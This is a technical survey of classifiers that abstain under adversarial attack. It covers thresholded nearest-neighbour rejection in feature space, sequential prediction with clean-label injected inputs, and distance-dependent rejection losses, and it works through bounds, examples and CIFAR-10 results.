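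The number of examples matters much less than the number of features, because m only multiplies the bound while n₂ is in the exponent. An exponentially large training set would still be a problem, because balls of radius τ around wrong-class examples could cover the whole sphere of radius r around F(x), so that every direction would hit one. Balcan and colleagues point out that the defender could in that case keep only a random sample of the examples.

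This doesn't contradict the halving theorem, because the defender doesn't know S and so can't search the points the adversary could have started from.

### Refusals of clean inputs

The bound doesn't count refusals, so the defender also needs the clean rejection rate to be low. It is low if the clean data form compact clusters. Suppose that N balls of radius τ/2 contain at least a share 1 − δ of the clean feature vectors, and that each ball has probability at least β. If the training set has

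$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{N}{\gamma}$$

examples, then with probability at least 1 − γ the rule refuses at most a share δ of clean inputs.

In the proof, the probability that all m training examples miss a given ball is at most (1 − β)^m, which is at most e^(−βm). With as many examples as the formula requires, the probability that they miss at least one of the N balls is therefore at most γ. If every ball contains an example, every clean vector in a ball is within τ of a stored vector, because the balls have radius τ/2. For 1,000 equally likely balls and γ = 1%, the formula gives about 11,500 examples.

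Balcan and colleagues also give a condition based on the doubling dimension d of the data. This is a measure of how many directions the data really vary in: doubling the radius of a ball around any data point multiplies the probability inside it by at most 2^d. If all feature vectors lie within a distance Δ of each other, the sufficient number of examples is

$$\left(\frac{2\Delta}{\tau}\right)^{d}\left(d\ln\frac{4\Delta}{\tau}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

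where δ is now the probability of an unlucky training set. With τ = Δ/5, d = 4 and δ = 1%, this is already about 166,000, more than three times the CIFAR-10 training set. So the defence wants a feature space with hundreds of dimensions, in which clean data vary in only a few while the adversary's directions spread over all of them.

### Choosing the threshold

Raising τ never increases the clean rejection rate and never lowers the robust error. A defender who can tolerate rejecting, say, 5% of clean images can therefore measure the distance from each clean test image to its nearest stored vector and use the smallest τ that rejects at most 5% of them.

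Alternatively, the defender can put a price on refusals and minimise

$$\ell(\tau) = E_{\mathrm{adv}}(\tau) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{nat}}(\tau),$$

where E_adv is the robust error, D_nat the clean rejection rate and λ the cost of a refusal. With λ = 1/2, two extra points of clean refusals are worth one point of robust error. This is an adversarial version of a rule that Chow proposed in 1970 for ordinary classifiers. On a fixed test set D_nat changes only where τ passes one of the measured distances, so there is a finite list of thresholds to try.

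For a defender who faces a series of related tasks, Balcan and colleagues' algorithm draws a threshold at random for each batch of data, favoring thresholds that would have done well on earlier batches. Under some conditions on the data, its average loss per batch approaches that of the best fixed threshold, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T, where T is the number of batches. Every method that uses E_adv depends on the model of the adversary, because the defender estimates the robust error by drawing random subspaces.

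The best threshold depends on the data. Balcan and colleagues work out a case where two classes fill short, widely separated segments of a line in a two-dimensional feature space. The best threshold here shrinks as the number of training examples grows, because clean inputs then have closer neighbours. If the penalty for refusing is small enough, the best threshold is zero and the rule refuses everything.

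### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Balcan and colleagues used contrastive learning to train a ResNet-18, a standard image network, to produce 512 features. Contrastive learning pulls the feature vectors of related images together and pushes others apart. The self-supervised version uses no labels and treats altered copies of the same photograph as related, while the supervised version treats all images with the same label as related. For each test image, they drew a random line through its feature vector and computed exactly whether any point on the line would receive a wrong label. They compared a linear last layer, which always assigns a label, with the thresholded nearest-neighbour rule.

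The rule has a second parameter, σ. Before labeling anything, it deletes every stored vector within σ of a vector from another class. The table shows the linear layer and some of the settings in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks*. Errors are images accepted with a wrong label, as a share of all test images.

| Features | Classifier | Error on clean images | Robust error | Clean rejection rate |
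|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised | Linear layer | 8.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-supervised | τ = 3, σ = 0 | 15.4% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Self-supervised | τ = 3, σ = 0.9τ | 7.2% | 9.4% | 12.9% |
| Self-supervised | τ = 3, σ = τ | 1.1% | 1.2% | 33.4% |
| Self-supervised | τ = 2, σ = τ | 2.1% | 3.1% | 49.9% |
| Supervised | Linear layer | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Supervised | τ = 3, σ = 0 | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
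| Supervised | τ = 3, σ = τ | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Supervised | τ = 2, σ = τ | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

The best setting, in the last row, has a total error of at most 8.1% even if we count every clean refusal as an error, as robust risk with rejection does. The self-supervised features are much harder to defend. Their lowest sum of robust error and clean refusals is 22.3%, and the settings with robust errors of 1.2% and 3.1% refuse a third and a half of all clean images.

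The linear layer's 100% follows from the geometry and would be the same for any network. A linear layer computes a score for each class and picks the highest. Along a line, each score changes at a constant rate, so the fastest-rising score is highest far out in one direction and the fastest-falling score is highest far out in the other. These scores belong to different classes, so at least one end of the line has a wrong label. Refusing inputs near the boundary wouldn't help, because the adversary can move far past it. The ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier also has a robust accuracy of roughly zero, so the threshold makes the difference.

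The bound for 512 features seems to imply almost no errors, so the 60.5% needs explaining. The bound is only useful if r is larger than τ. When r exceeds τ by 4%, the bound is already about 0.01%, so nearly all the failures must be images that had a wrong-class example within about τ of them before the attack. The experiment therefore mostly measures how often images of different classes lie close together in feature space. Deleting the stored vectors that cause this lowers the robust error, but it also raises the clean rejection rate because some images lose their only close neighbours.

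The exact attack is slow when the adversary's subspace has many dimensions, so for larger ones Balcan and colleagues used a greedy attack, which tries only the points of the subspace closest to each stored vector. With the supervised features and τ = 1, the share of images on which the classifier accepts no wrong label falls from 94.5% when the subspace is a line to 74.7% when it has 200 dimensions. Balcan and colleagues consider the greedy attack a good approximation for small thresholds. It is a poor test for large ones, because it leaves the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier with 93.5% accuracy against a random line, while the exact attack reduces that to about zero. In this test they report rejections only among images that nearest neighbour mislabels, so the clean rejection rate is unknown.

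### Random directions and chosen ones

An adversary who can choose the direction defeats the defence by moving F(x) exactly onto a stored vector from another class. The distance is then zero, so the rule gives the wrong label whatever the threshold. No other rejecting classifier does much better, because the adversary can turn any input into a copy of a clean input from another class. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2024) concede in *Can non-Lipschitz networks be robust?*, a set of slides on the work, that an adversary who can make large moves in all directions always wins.

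The adversary doesn't need to aim precisely. In the example with τ = 0.9r, any direction within 64 degrees of a wrong-class vector brings the adversary within τ of it. The theorem works because a random direction in 512 dimensions is almost always within a few degrees of a right angle to any given target, so it almost never comes within 64 degrees. An adversary who knows even roughly where the other class lies can choose a direction within that angle.

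Balcan and colleagues extend the theorem to directions that are not quite random. If the distribution over subspaces has a density at most κ times the uniform density, the bound grows in proportion to κ. When the bound starts at 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, some directions could be a trillion times likelier than under a uniform draw and the robust error would still be at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. But the extension doesn't cover an attacker who aims at a target, because a direction drawn evenly from within 45 degrees of the target has a density more than 10⁷⁶ times the uniform one.

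Attacks such as PGD look for pixel changes that push the features towards a wrong label. The network determines which feature movements a small pixel change can cause, so the attacker may not be able to push in every direction. Whether the possible movements form a random low-dimensional subspace is an empirical question, and the experiment doesn't answer it, because it draws the directions at random and never alters a pixel. There is some reason to doubt that they do, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the network has only 512 features, which leaves more than enough pixel values to move the features in every direction, at least by a little. If the adversary controls all 512 dimensions, the bound guarantees nothing.

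Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that their model is an abstraction. They have in mind a network that has already been trained, perhaps adversarially, but whose robust error is still too high, and they suggest changing its last layer so that it refuses inputs too different from the training data. This advice seems reasonable but limited. The impossibility theorem is a good argument against forcing an answer everywhere in feature space, and it doesn't depend on the attacker being weak. The evidence that refusing is enough is much less convincing, because it assumes a weak attacker.

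The model may fit some cases outside image recognition better. Balcan and colleagues describe a public rating of employers that uses the ratio of managers to other staff. A company can set this ratio to any value by changing job titles, so unlimited moves are realistic here. The company can change only a few such things, and the rating body has to publish its rule before seeing how companies respond. The guarantee still requires that changing these few things doesn't happen to move a company towards the features of a good employer. This is a strong assumption, because companies choose what to manipulate with the rating in mind.

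The assumption that networks must be non-Lipschitz is also questionable. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the classes in real image data sets are well separated, and proved that for such data a function that changes only slowly around each image can be both accurate and robust. If training could find such a function, small pixel changes would cause only small movements in feature space, and a plain classifier could handle them without rejecting inputs. Current training methods don't find one, as the RobustBench leader's 75% robust accuracy shows.

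## The case from sequential prediction with injected inputs

An adversary who can choose the direction in which features move defeats the defence of Balcan and colleagues. In sequential prediction the adversary has even more freedom, since it may submit any input, yet refusing provably helps. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner (the algorithm that makes the predictions) sees the correct label after each one, so unlike a finished classifier it can learn from its mistakes.

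### Clean inputs, injected inputs and true labels

Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, set up a game of T rounds. Before it starts, the adversary fixes a distribution over inputs and a function f* that gives every input its correct label, 0 or 1. The learner knows a class F of functions that contains f*, but doesn't know which of them is f*. Each round has four steps:

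1. The adversary decides whether to inject an input.
2. If it injects, it picks any input it likes. Otherwise nature draws a clean input from the distribution.
3. The learner sees the input and answers 0, answers 1 or refuses.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The learner is penalized for every mistake, but for a refusal only if the input was clean. The adversary may inject inputs in any number of rounds, even all of them. The learner is never told which inputs were injected, so it can't compute its own score, as Heinzler (2025) points out in the master's thesis *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*.

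The adversary may inject any input, including a repeat of an earlier clean input or one that the distribution would never produce. Injected inputs are not bounded perturbations of original inputs, and the model has no metric or radius, so the halving theorem doesn't apply. The adversary can't falsify labels, because f* labels the injected inputs too, which is why the setting is called clean-label injection. An injected input can still do harm because the learner has to respond to it and because it becomes part of the history that the learner uses to judge later inputs.

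*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits these rules well. A processor can guess which way a program will branch and start work on that branch before it has finished evaluating the condition. A wrong guess wastes work and waiting wastes time, but the program's result is correct either way. The aim is to speed up ordinary programs without letting hostile ones slow the machine down, so waiting counts as a loss only on the ordinary ones.

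### Two dimensions, and thresholds on a line

How well a learner can do depends on the class F. F shatters a set of points if its functions can label them in every possible way, and the VC dimension of F is the size of the largest set it shatters.

A threshold function on the interval from 0 to 1 labels x as 1 if x ≥ a and as 0 otherwise, for some threshold a. The class of these functions has VC dimension 1, because a single point can have either label, but no threshold labels the smaller of two points 1 and the larger 0. If all inputs are clean, a learner that predicts with any threshold consistent with the labels so far makes about log T mistakes.

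The Littlestone dimension of F equals, up to a constant factor, the number of mistakes that an adversary who picks the inputs can force on the best learner that must always answer. In a tree of inputs, the correct label of each input, 0 or 1, determines the next one. F shatters the tree if, for every path through it, some function in F gives all the labels along that path. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that F shatters.

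The Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite. The adversary first asks for the label of 0.5. If the correct label is 0, the threshold lies above 0.5 and the adversary asks about 0.75 next. If the correct label is 1, it asks about 0.25. The adversary can keep halving the remaining interval forever, because either label is always possible for its midpoint. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can simulate the whole game in advance and choose the threshold that makes every answer wrong, so the learner makes T mistakes in T rounds. A randomized learner still errs in half of the rounds on average if the threshold is random.

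The argument requires inputs with unlimited precision. If the inputs are 32-bit numbers, there are only about four billion different thresholds, and a learner that predicts by majority vote among those still possible makes at most 32 mistakes. This bound is weaker for richer classes, which have vastly more functions.

A learner that can refuse inputs can avoid all mistakes, even with unlimited precision. It answers only when all thresholds consistent with the past agree on the label, and it refuses any input in the gap between the largest input labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. To bound how many clean inputs it refuses, suppose n clean inputs have arrived, including the current one. A clean input can lie in the gap left by the others only if it is the closest to the threshold on its side, so at most two of the n can. Every order of the clean inputs is equally likely, so the current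 one is among those two with probability at most 2/n. Injected inputs can only narrow the gap, so they don't raise this probability. Summing over T rounds gives an expected total of at most about 2 log T refused clean inputs, or 28 in a million rounds, however many inputs the adversary injects.

### Answering without being certain

Refusing to predict whenever the label is uncertain works for thresholds but fails for slightly richer classes. One example is the class of functions that are 1 inside one interval and 0 outside it, which has VC dimension 2. If the true interval is so short that clean inputs practically never land in it, the learner receives only 0 labels. Each new input could still lie in some short interval that contains none of the earlier ones, so its label is never certain and the learner refuses practically every clean input.

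A sensible learner would answer 0 when the nearest earlier inputs on both sides are labeled 0. This rule is wrong at most once, because the mistake shows the learner where the interval is. To do the same for other classes, the learner needs a measure of how much it would learn from a mistake.

Goel and colleagues found one for a learner that knows the clean distribution. Let V be the set of functions in F that agree with all the labels so far, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh clean inputs. In the interval example, ρ₁ stays near 1 because V still allows either label for almost every new input. But ρ₂ falls as inputs labeled 0 accumulate, because two inputs can both be labeled 1 only if no earlier input labeled 0 lies between them.

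Their algorithm starts with k equal to the VC dimension d. For each input x, it splits V into V₀, the functions that label x as 0, and V₁, those that label it as 1. If ρ_k(V₀) and ρ_k(V₁) are both at least 60% of ρ_k(V), the learner refuses. Otherwise it answers with the label whose part has the larger ρ_k. If that answer is wrong, the learner keeps the other part, and ρ_k falls by at least 40%. After about 2k log T mistakes, ρ_k drops to T^(−k) and the algorithm moves down to k − 1. Summing over all the levels gives O(d² log T) mistakes. The learner refuses at most 6d clean inputs in expectation.

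Predicting by majority vote over a finite list of functions that approximates every function in F on clean inputs can fail when inputs are injected. A function that is nearly right on clean inputs can be wrong on injected ones, so after a few injections there may be no function on the list that agrees with all the labels.

### One potential for all levels

Goel and colleagues conjectured that the number of mistakes should grow with d and not d². Blanchard and colleagues proved this with a learner that tracks all levels at once. Their weighted shattering potential is

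$$\Theta_\beta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V),$$

where ρ₀(V) is 1 as long as V contains any function, and β is a positive number that the learner chooses. The learner refuses if Θ(V₀) and Θ(V₁) both exceed ¾Θ(V). Otherwise it answers with the label of the larger one, and it updates V only after a mistake.

The bound on mistakes takes two lines. The potential is at most (1+β)^d at the start, and it never falls below 1 because f* always stays in V. Each mistake multiplies it by ¾ or less, so

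$$\text{mistakes} \;\le\; \frac{d\,\log(1+\beta)}{\log(4/3)} .$$

For the refusals, suppose V₀ and V₁ both shatter some set A of clean inputs. Then V shatters A together with x. Let σ_k(V, x) be the probability that V shatters x together with k fresh clean inputs. Counting the shattered sets in V₀ and V₁ gives

$$\Theta(V_0) + \Theta(V_1) \;\le\; \Theta(V) + \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \beta^k \sigma_k(V,x) .$$

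When the learner refuses, the left side is more than 1.5Θ(V), so the sum on the right must be more than Θ(V)/2. If x is clean, σ_k(V, x) averages ρ_{k+1}(V). Each term of the sum then averages 1/β times a later term of the potential, so the sum averages at most Θ(V)/β. By Markov's inequality, a clean input makes the sum exceed Θ(V)/2 with probability at most 2/β. The expected number of clean refusals in T rounds is thus at most 2T/β.

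With d = 10 and T = β = one million, the learner makes at most about 480 mistakes and refuses at most two clean inputs in expectation. The older bounds are about 1,400 mistakes and 60 refusals. Lowering β to 1,000 halves the mistake bound to 240 but raises the refusal bound to 2,000. Neither bound depends on the number of injected inputs.

For thresholds with clean inputs spread evenly over the interval, the potential is 1 + βw, where w is the width of the gap. The learner never refuses while w is above 1/β. It gives the label that would leave the larger part of the gap if correct, so each mistake at least halves the gap. With β at one million, it can make at most 22 mistakes before the gap is so narrow that it refuses everything inside it, and by then clean inputs hardly ever land there. The cautious learner makes no mistakes but refuses about 28 clean inputs, so which learner is better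 depends on how much worse a mistake is than a refusal.

However, the learner must know the clean distribution extremely well. Edelman and Goel, in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, point out that the algorithm of Goel and colleagues needs exact answers to questions about that distribution, and that estimating them naively would take T^O(d) samples. In the example above, even T^d is 10^60. The new potential depends on the same probabilities.

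### Learning without knowing the clean distribution

A learner that doesn't know the distribution must rely on the history, which the adversary has contaminated. In this setting, the results also depend on whether the adversary is oblivious or adaptive. An oblivious adversary decides before the game what to inject and when, while an adaptive one can base these choices on the learner's answers and the clean inputs so far. The table gives the main guarantees, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

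| Source | Class | Adversary | Mistakes | Clean refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | VC dimension 1 | adaptive | √T | √T |
| Edelman and Goel | linear classifiers in the plane | adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | any class of VC dimension d | oblivious | T^(3/4) | d²T^(3/4) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | any class of VC dimension d | oblivious | √(dT) | √(dT) |

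Goel and colleagues replace the shattering probability with the number of earlier inputs whose labels would be in doubt if the learner removed them from its history. This number drops by at least a fixed amount whenever an answer is wrong. They prove that this works for classes of VC dimension 1 and use a similar method for axis-aligned rectangles.

Heinzler found mistakes in these arguments. The original algorithm for VC dimension 1 answered with whichever label had the larger count. On thresholds, once enough inputs with the label 0 had arrived, it would answer 1 on every doubtful input, and being wrong did not reduce the count, so the claimed limit on mistakes failed. On doubtful inputs, the repaired algorithm either gives the label of a fixed reference function or refuses to answer. Heinzler also corrects the proof of a lemma that limits how many clean inputs an adversary could make the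 learner refuse. The later version of the 2023 paper includes the repaired algorithm and an acknowledgment that Heinzler and Edelman pointed out errors.

For rectangles in p dimensions, the thesis arrives at p√(T log T) mistakes, whereas the theorem in the 2023 paper has √(pT log T), even though the thesis describes its proof as only a more detailed version of the original. The results differ because the two proofs count the clean inputs labelled 0 that an adversary could make the learner refuse differently. Heinzler's count is p times larger and looks right, because such inputs can lie just outside each of the rectangle's 2p faces. None of these corrections concerns the theorem for a known distribution, which Heinzler restates unchanged.

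Edelman and Goel prove that the gap between √T and log T is real, using a tree in which every node has many children. Each function in the class labels the nodes on one path from the root as 1 and all others as 0, so the VC dimension is 1. A game of a million rounds has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. In each block, the inputs are random picks from the 1,000 children of one node on the true path. Only one of those children is also on the path, and the next block uses its children.

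One block, chosen at random, contains the clean inputs, and the adversary injects all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which one is clean. Until the child on the path appears, answering 0 on a new child is wrong with probability at least 1/1,000. Refusing is an error with about the same probability, because the block is the clean one with probability 1/1,000. The learner's expected number of errors is at least about 370. A learner that knows the distribution would make at most 48 mistakes and would, in expectation, refuse at most two clean inputs.

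Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension d. Their algorithm runs many learners, each with a different assumption about which past inputs were clean, and combines their answers. One of these assumptions is correct, and the combination does nearly as well as the learner that uses it. The algorithm can trade mistakes against refusals, making T^(3α) mistakes and about d²T^(1−α) refusals over T rounds for any α up to 1/3. Their lower bound rules out only T^α mistakes with T^(1−α) refusals, which left a wide gap between the two bounds.

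For every 0 ≤ α < 1, Blanchard and colleagues give a learner that makes O(T^α) mistakes and O(dT^(1−α)) expected clean refusals against an oblivious adversary. They also prove that, for some class of VC dimension d, no learner can beat both rates by more than a constant factor. Lowering the exponent of T for mistakes from 1/2 to 1/4 therefore requires raising the exponent for refusals from 1/2 to 3/4. A learner that knows the distribution can do much better, with logarithmically many mistakes and a constant number of refusals at once.

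### How the optimal learner copes with a contaminated history

An adversary can ruin an estimate of ρ_k from past inputs by injecting copies. The estimate is the fraction of sets of k past inputs that could still have any combination of labels, given only the labels of the other past inputs. This would be a good estimate if all inputs were clean. But if an input occurs many times and the learner forgets the label of one copy, the other copies still determine it, so a set that includes a copy is not free to have any labels. The copies do increase the total number of sets, so the fraction shrinks towards zero even though the learner has learned nothing new.

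Blanchard and colleagues therefore skip the division and add up β^k over all free sets, where k is the size of the set and β is now a small number. A new input can multiply this total by at most 1 + β, a mistake multiplies it by at most ¾, and the total never falls below 1. So the number of mistakes can't exceed roughly 3.5βT.

The total doesn't depend on the order of the history, so the proof can rearrange the inputs and place the clean ones last, in random order. Any history contains at most about 2d/β inputs that the learner would refuse if they came last. The i-th clean input is therefore one of them with probability at most about 2d/(βi), and summing over i gives at most about (2d/β) log T refusals of clean inputs. Giving older inputs a larger weight removes the logarithm.

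The simpler version, without the weights, has explicit constants. With d = 10, a million rounds and β = √(d/T), or about 0.003, the learner makes at most about 10,900 mistakes and, in expectation, refuses at most about 39,000 clean inputs. The true numbers may be far lower than these worst-case bounds, but the guarantee is much weaker than the 480 mistakes and two refusals for a learner that knows the distribution.

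### Adaptive adversaries and hidden labels

Rearranging the clean inputs only works if the injected inputs stay the same. An adaptive adversary chooses its injections after seeing earlier clean inputs, so a different order would have led to different injections. This problem doesn't arise when the distribution is known, and both algorithms for that case withstand adaptive adversaries.

When the learner doesn't know the distribution, Yu and Blanchard need the class to have finite reduction dimension, a condition that limits how many different sets V a few labels can produce on a given set of inputs. Linear classifiers satisfy it. Blanchard and colleagues improve the resulting bounds to match the bounds for oblivious adversaries in T, up to logarithmic factors, but the other factors are very large. For linear classifiers in p dimensions, the bound on mistakes includes a term of order p⁵ log⁵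 T. With p = 2 and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million before any constant, which is more than the number of rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing for streams of that length. Whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable against an adaptive adversary when the distribution is unknown is still open.

Edelman and Goel's result for linear classifiers in the plane is still notable, because earlier work had proved that injecting correctly labeled examples can defeat every learner for this class that must always answer. In that earlier setting, the attacker may inject any number of training examples to spoil the prediction for one test input. Doing so gains the attacker little in the sequential game, because the learner loses only one point for that input and can decline to answer on the injected ones.

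Another assumption, called full feedback, is that the learner sees the correct label even after refusing to answer. This suits the processor but not a diagnostic program, which may never learn what was wrong with a patient it declined to diagnose. With censored feedback, the learner sees the label only if it answered. This barely affects a learner that knows the distribution, because it has to update V only after mistakes, and it makes mistakes only when it answers.

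When the distribution is unknown, storing only the inputs whose labels are visible would bias the history, because the learner's decisions would determine which inputs it contains. Blanchard and colleagues instead store every input without its label, use labels only after mistakes, and reset V to the full class F at regular intervals. Against an oblivious adversary, this gives the same rates as full feedback, except for at most about d log³ T extra refusals on clean inputs.

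All these bounds also assume that the labels contain no noise and that the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that includes f*. Heinzler takes a first step toward handling noise, with a rule for learning thresholds when each label is wrong with a fixed probability and the learner knows the clean distribution. For photographs, nobody can name a small class that is certain to contain the correct classifier, and a deployed image classifier rarely receives the correct label after each picture.

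## The case that the answer depends on the price of rejecting

The sequential game has no penalty for rejecting injected inputs, and robust risk with rejection has none for rejecting altered images, however slight the change. Chen and colleagues object that this rewards classifiers for rejecting inputs they could easily have labelled. They cite a handwritten-digit classifier trained with a published method, which rejects under 2% of clean images and scores well by this measure. Yet for 99.3% of the test images, it rejects some version in which no pixel has changed by more than a twentieth of the attack radius. They propose making the penalty for rejection depend on how far the adversary has moved the input.

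### A price for every distance

A rejection loss ℓ(r) is the price of refusing an input that an adversary has moved by a distance r. It lies between 0 and 1, where 1 is the price of a wrong label, and it never rises as r grows. Chen and colleagues use two kinds, a step and a ramp:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{step}}(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r \le \alpha_0\varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ramp}}(r) = \Big(1-\frac{r}{\varepsilon}\Big)^{t}$$

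With a radius of 8/255, a step rejection loss at α₀ = 1/2 penalizes refusing an image that the adversary has altered by 3/255 as much as mislabelling it, but doesn't penalize refusing one altered by 5/255. The linear ramp (t = 1) gives these refusals losses of 0.625 and 0.375.

The adversary looks through the perturbation ball for the point that costs the classifier most. The total robust loss is the average of this worst cost over the clean inputs:

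$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon} c(x')\Big], \qquad c(x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(x') = y \\ \ell(d(x,x')) & \text{if } f(x') = \bot \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The people who train a classifier often don't know what price its users will face. Chen and colleagues therefore also define a measure with an adjustable cut-off α between 0 and 1, the stratified robust risk at α:

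$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f,\alpha) = \Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\, \exists\, x' : d(x,x') \le \alpha\varepsilon,\ f(x') \ne y \ \ \text{or}\ \ \exists\, x'' : d(x,x'') \le \varepsilon,\ f(x'') \notin \{y,\bot\} \,\big]$$

Within αε of a clean input x, the classifier has to give the correct label. Between αε and ε, it may also refuse. At α = 0, the inner ball contains only x, and the formula becomes Tramèr's robust risk with rejection. At α = 1, every refusal in the ball is an error, which gives the ordinary robust risk. A classifier that never refuses has the same risk for every α.

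Chen and colleagues call the plot of stratified risk against α the curve of robust error, and the plot of one minus that risk the robustness curve. The risk never falls as α increases, because refusals inside the inner ball count as errors and the ball grows with α.

### From the curve to the total loss

Anyone who has this curve can work out the total robust loss for any price that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at distance ε. If s(α) is the stratified risk at α, then

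$$L_\varepsilon(f;\ell) = -\int_0^1 s(\alpha)\, d\ell(\alpha\varepsilon) .$$

For the linear ramp, this is the area under the curve. Suppose the adversary cannot get an input mislabelled, and the nearest rejected point is at distance aε. The adversary moves the input there and causes a loss of 1 − a. On the curve, this input counts as an error for every α from a to 1, so it also adds 1 − a to the area. An input that the adversary can get mislabelled adds 1 to both the loss and the area, and an input with only correct labels in its ball adds nothing to either.

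For a ramp with exponent t, the total loss is

$$t\int_0^1 s(\alpha)(1-\alpha)^{t-1}\, d\alpha ,$$

a weighted average of the curve. The average α under these weights is 1/(t+1), so a steeper ramp mostly measures behaviour at small perturbations. A step at α₀ picks out a single point of the curve, and the total loss is s(α₀).

### How much radius a refusal buys

The main theorem starts from a plain classifier f\* and adds a consistency check of radius δε, which gives a rejecting classifier f_δ. Refusing near the boundary was not new, since *Playing it Safe* (2019) had already used such a rule as a baseline. The theorem bounds the stratified risk of f_δ for every α and δ between 0 and 1:

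$$R^{\mathrm{rej}}_\varepsilon(f_\delta,\alpha) \le R_{\varepsilon'}(f^*), \qquad \varepsilon' = \max\{(\alpha+\delta)\varepsilon,\ (1-\delta)\varepsilon\}$$

The proof shows that f\* fails at radius ε′ on every input where f_δ fails. Let x be such an input. If f_δ rejects some x′ within αε of x, then f\* gives different labels to x′ and to some point within δε of x′. At least one of those labels is wrong, and both points lie within (α+δ)ε of x. If f_δ instead mislabels a point within αε of x, f\* mislabels that point too.

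The other possibility is that f_δ accepts and mislabels some x″ within ε of x. The midpoint argument from the doubling theorem then applies if we replace the midpoint with the point a fraction δ of the way from x″ to x. This point is at most δε from x″, so f\* mislabels it too, and it is at most (1−δ)ε from x.

Chen and colleagues assume that the distance comes from a norm, so such a point always exists. They state the theorem for two classes, but the argument depends only on whether a label is y, so it also holds for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

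A larger δ raises (α+δ)ε and lowers (1−δ)ε. The maximum of the two is smallest when they are equal, at δ = (1−α)/2, which gives

$$\varepsilon' = \frac{(1+\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{2} .$$

This is the average of αε, the radius up to which the classifier must answer, and ε, the radius up to which it must not make mistakes. The table shows what this average implies for a rejecting classifier at 8/255.

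| α | Best δ | Radius at which the plain classifier must be robust | Gain in radius from rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 4/255 | 2 times |
| 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/255 | 1.6 times |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 6/255 | 1.33 times |
| 3/4 | 1/8 | 7/255 | 1.14 times |
| 1 | 0 | 8/255 | none |

The first row is Tramèr's doubling theorem. In later rows the gain factor, 2/(1+α), falls steadily to 1, which is no gain. For a defender whose plain classifier is robust at 6/255, the formula also means that each extra 1/255 of protection against wrong labels takes 1/255 off the range in which the classifier reliably answers.

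### Two points with a price

On the line with inputs at −1 and +1, a classifier with zero stratified risk must answer "minus" everywhere within αε of −1 and "plus" everywhere within αε of +1. It must also never answer "plus" within ε of −1. The nearest point to −1 that has to get the label "plus" is 1 − αε, at a distance of 2 − αε. The requirements are therefore compatible exactly when 2 − αε is greater than ε, or

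$$\varepsilon\,(1+\alpha) < 2 .$$

The limit is 2 for α = 0 and 1 for α = 1, as in the earlier table for this example. It is 4/3 for α = 1/2.

The example can also be solved for any rejection loss ℓ. If ε is between 1 and 2, the adversary can move either input to any point from 1 − ε to ε − 1. Any label in that interval is wrong for one of the inputs, so the average loss is at least 1/2. If the classifier instead refuses the whole interval, which begins at distance 2 − ε from each input, its loss is ℓ(2 − ε). The lowest total robust loss is therefore the smaller of 1/2 and ℓ(2 − ε). Refusing beats always giving the same label only up to ε = 4/3 under the linear ramp, and up to about 1.73 under a ramp with t = 4. Beyond these radii, the best classifier always gives the same label and gets one of the two inputs wrong.

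### Inputs at different distances from the boundary

Chen and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a plain classifier f\* that labels every clean input correctly and has a boundary at least 3ε/4 from all of them. They choose δ = 1/4. For ε = 8/255, the rejecting classifier answers correctly for changes up to 4/255, and either answers correctly or refuses for changes between 4/255 and 8/255. Its stratified risk is zero for α up to 1/2. The plain classifier fails on every input between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary, so if 30% of inputs are in that range, its robust risk is 30%.

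If refusing larger perturbations also incurs a loss, the comparison becomes closer. For an input at distance r from the boundary, the nearest refused point is r − δε away, so the input incurs a loss of ℓ(r − δε) when r is between (1−δ)ε and (1+δ)ε. Some of these inputs are more than ε from the boundary, so f_δ incurs a loss on inputs that f\* labels correctly under every attack.

Under the linear ramp, the rejecting classifier has an average loss of 0.375 on inputs spread evenly between 6/255 and 8/255 from the boundary, compared with 1 for the plain classifier. On inputs spread evenly between 8/255 and 10/255, its average loss is 0.125 and the plain classifier's is 0. The rejecting classifier therefore has the lower total loss as long as the outer band holds fewer than five times as many inputs as the inner band. With 10% of inputs in the inner band and 90% in the outer band, its total loss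 is 15%, compared with 10% for the plain classifier.

### Is the smaller factor the best possible?

Chen and colleagues call their bound tight because, for every α, they construct data on which no classifier beats it. The data have two common points far apart, at −4ε and 4ε, and two rare points with opposite labels, at −αε/4 and αε/4. The adversary can move both rare points to 0, so every classifier fails on one of them.

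The example is equally compatible with a theorem that needs a much smaller radius, because the plain classifier's robust risk is the same at radius zero as at (1+α)ε/2. That classifier has its threshold at −ε, so it mislabels the rare point at −αε/4 even when nobody has altered it.

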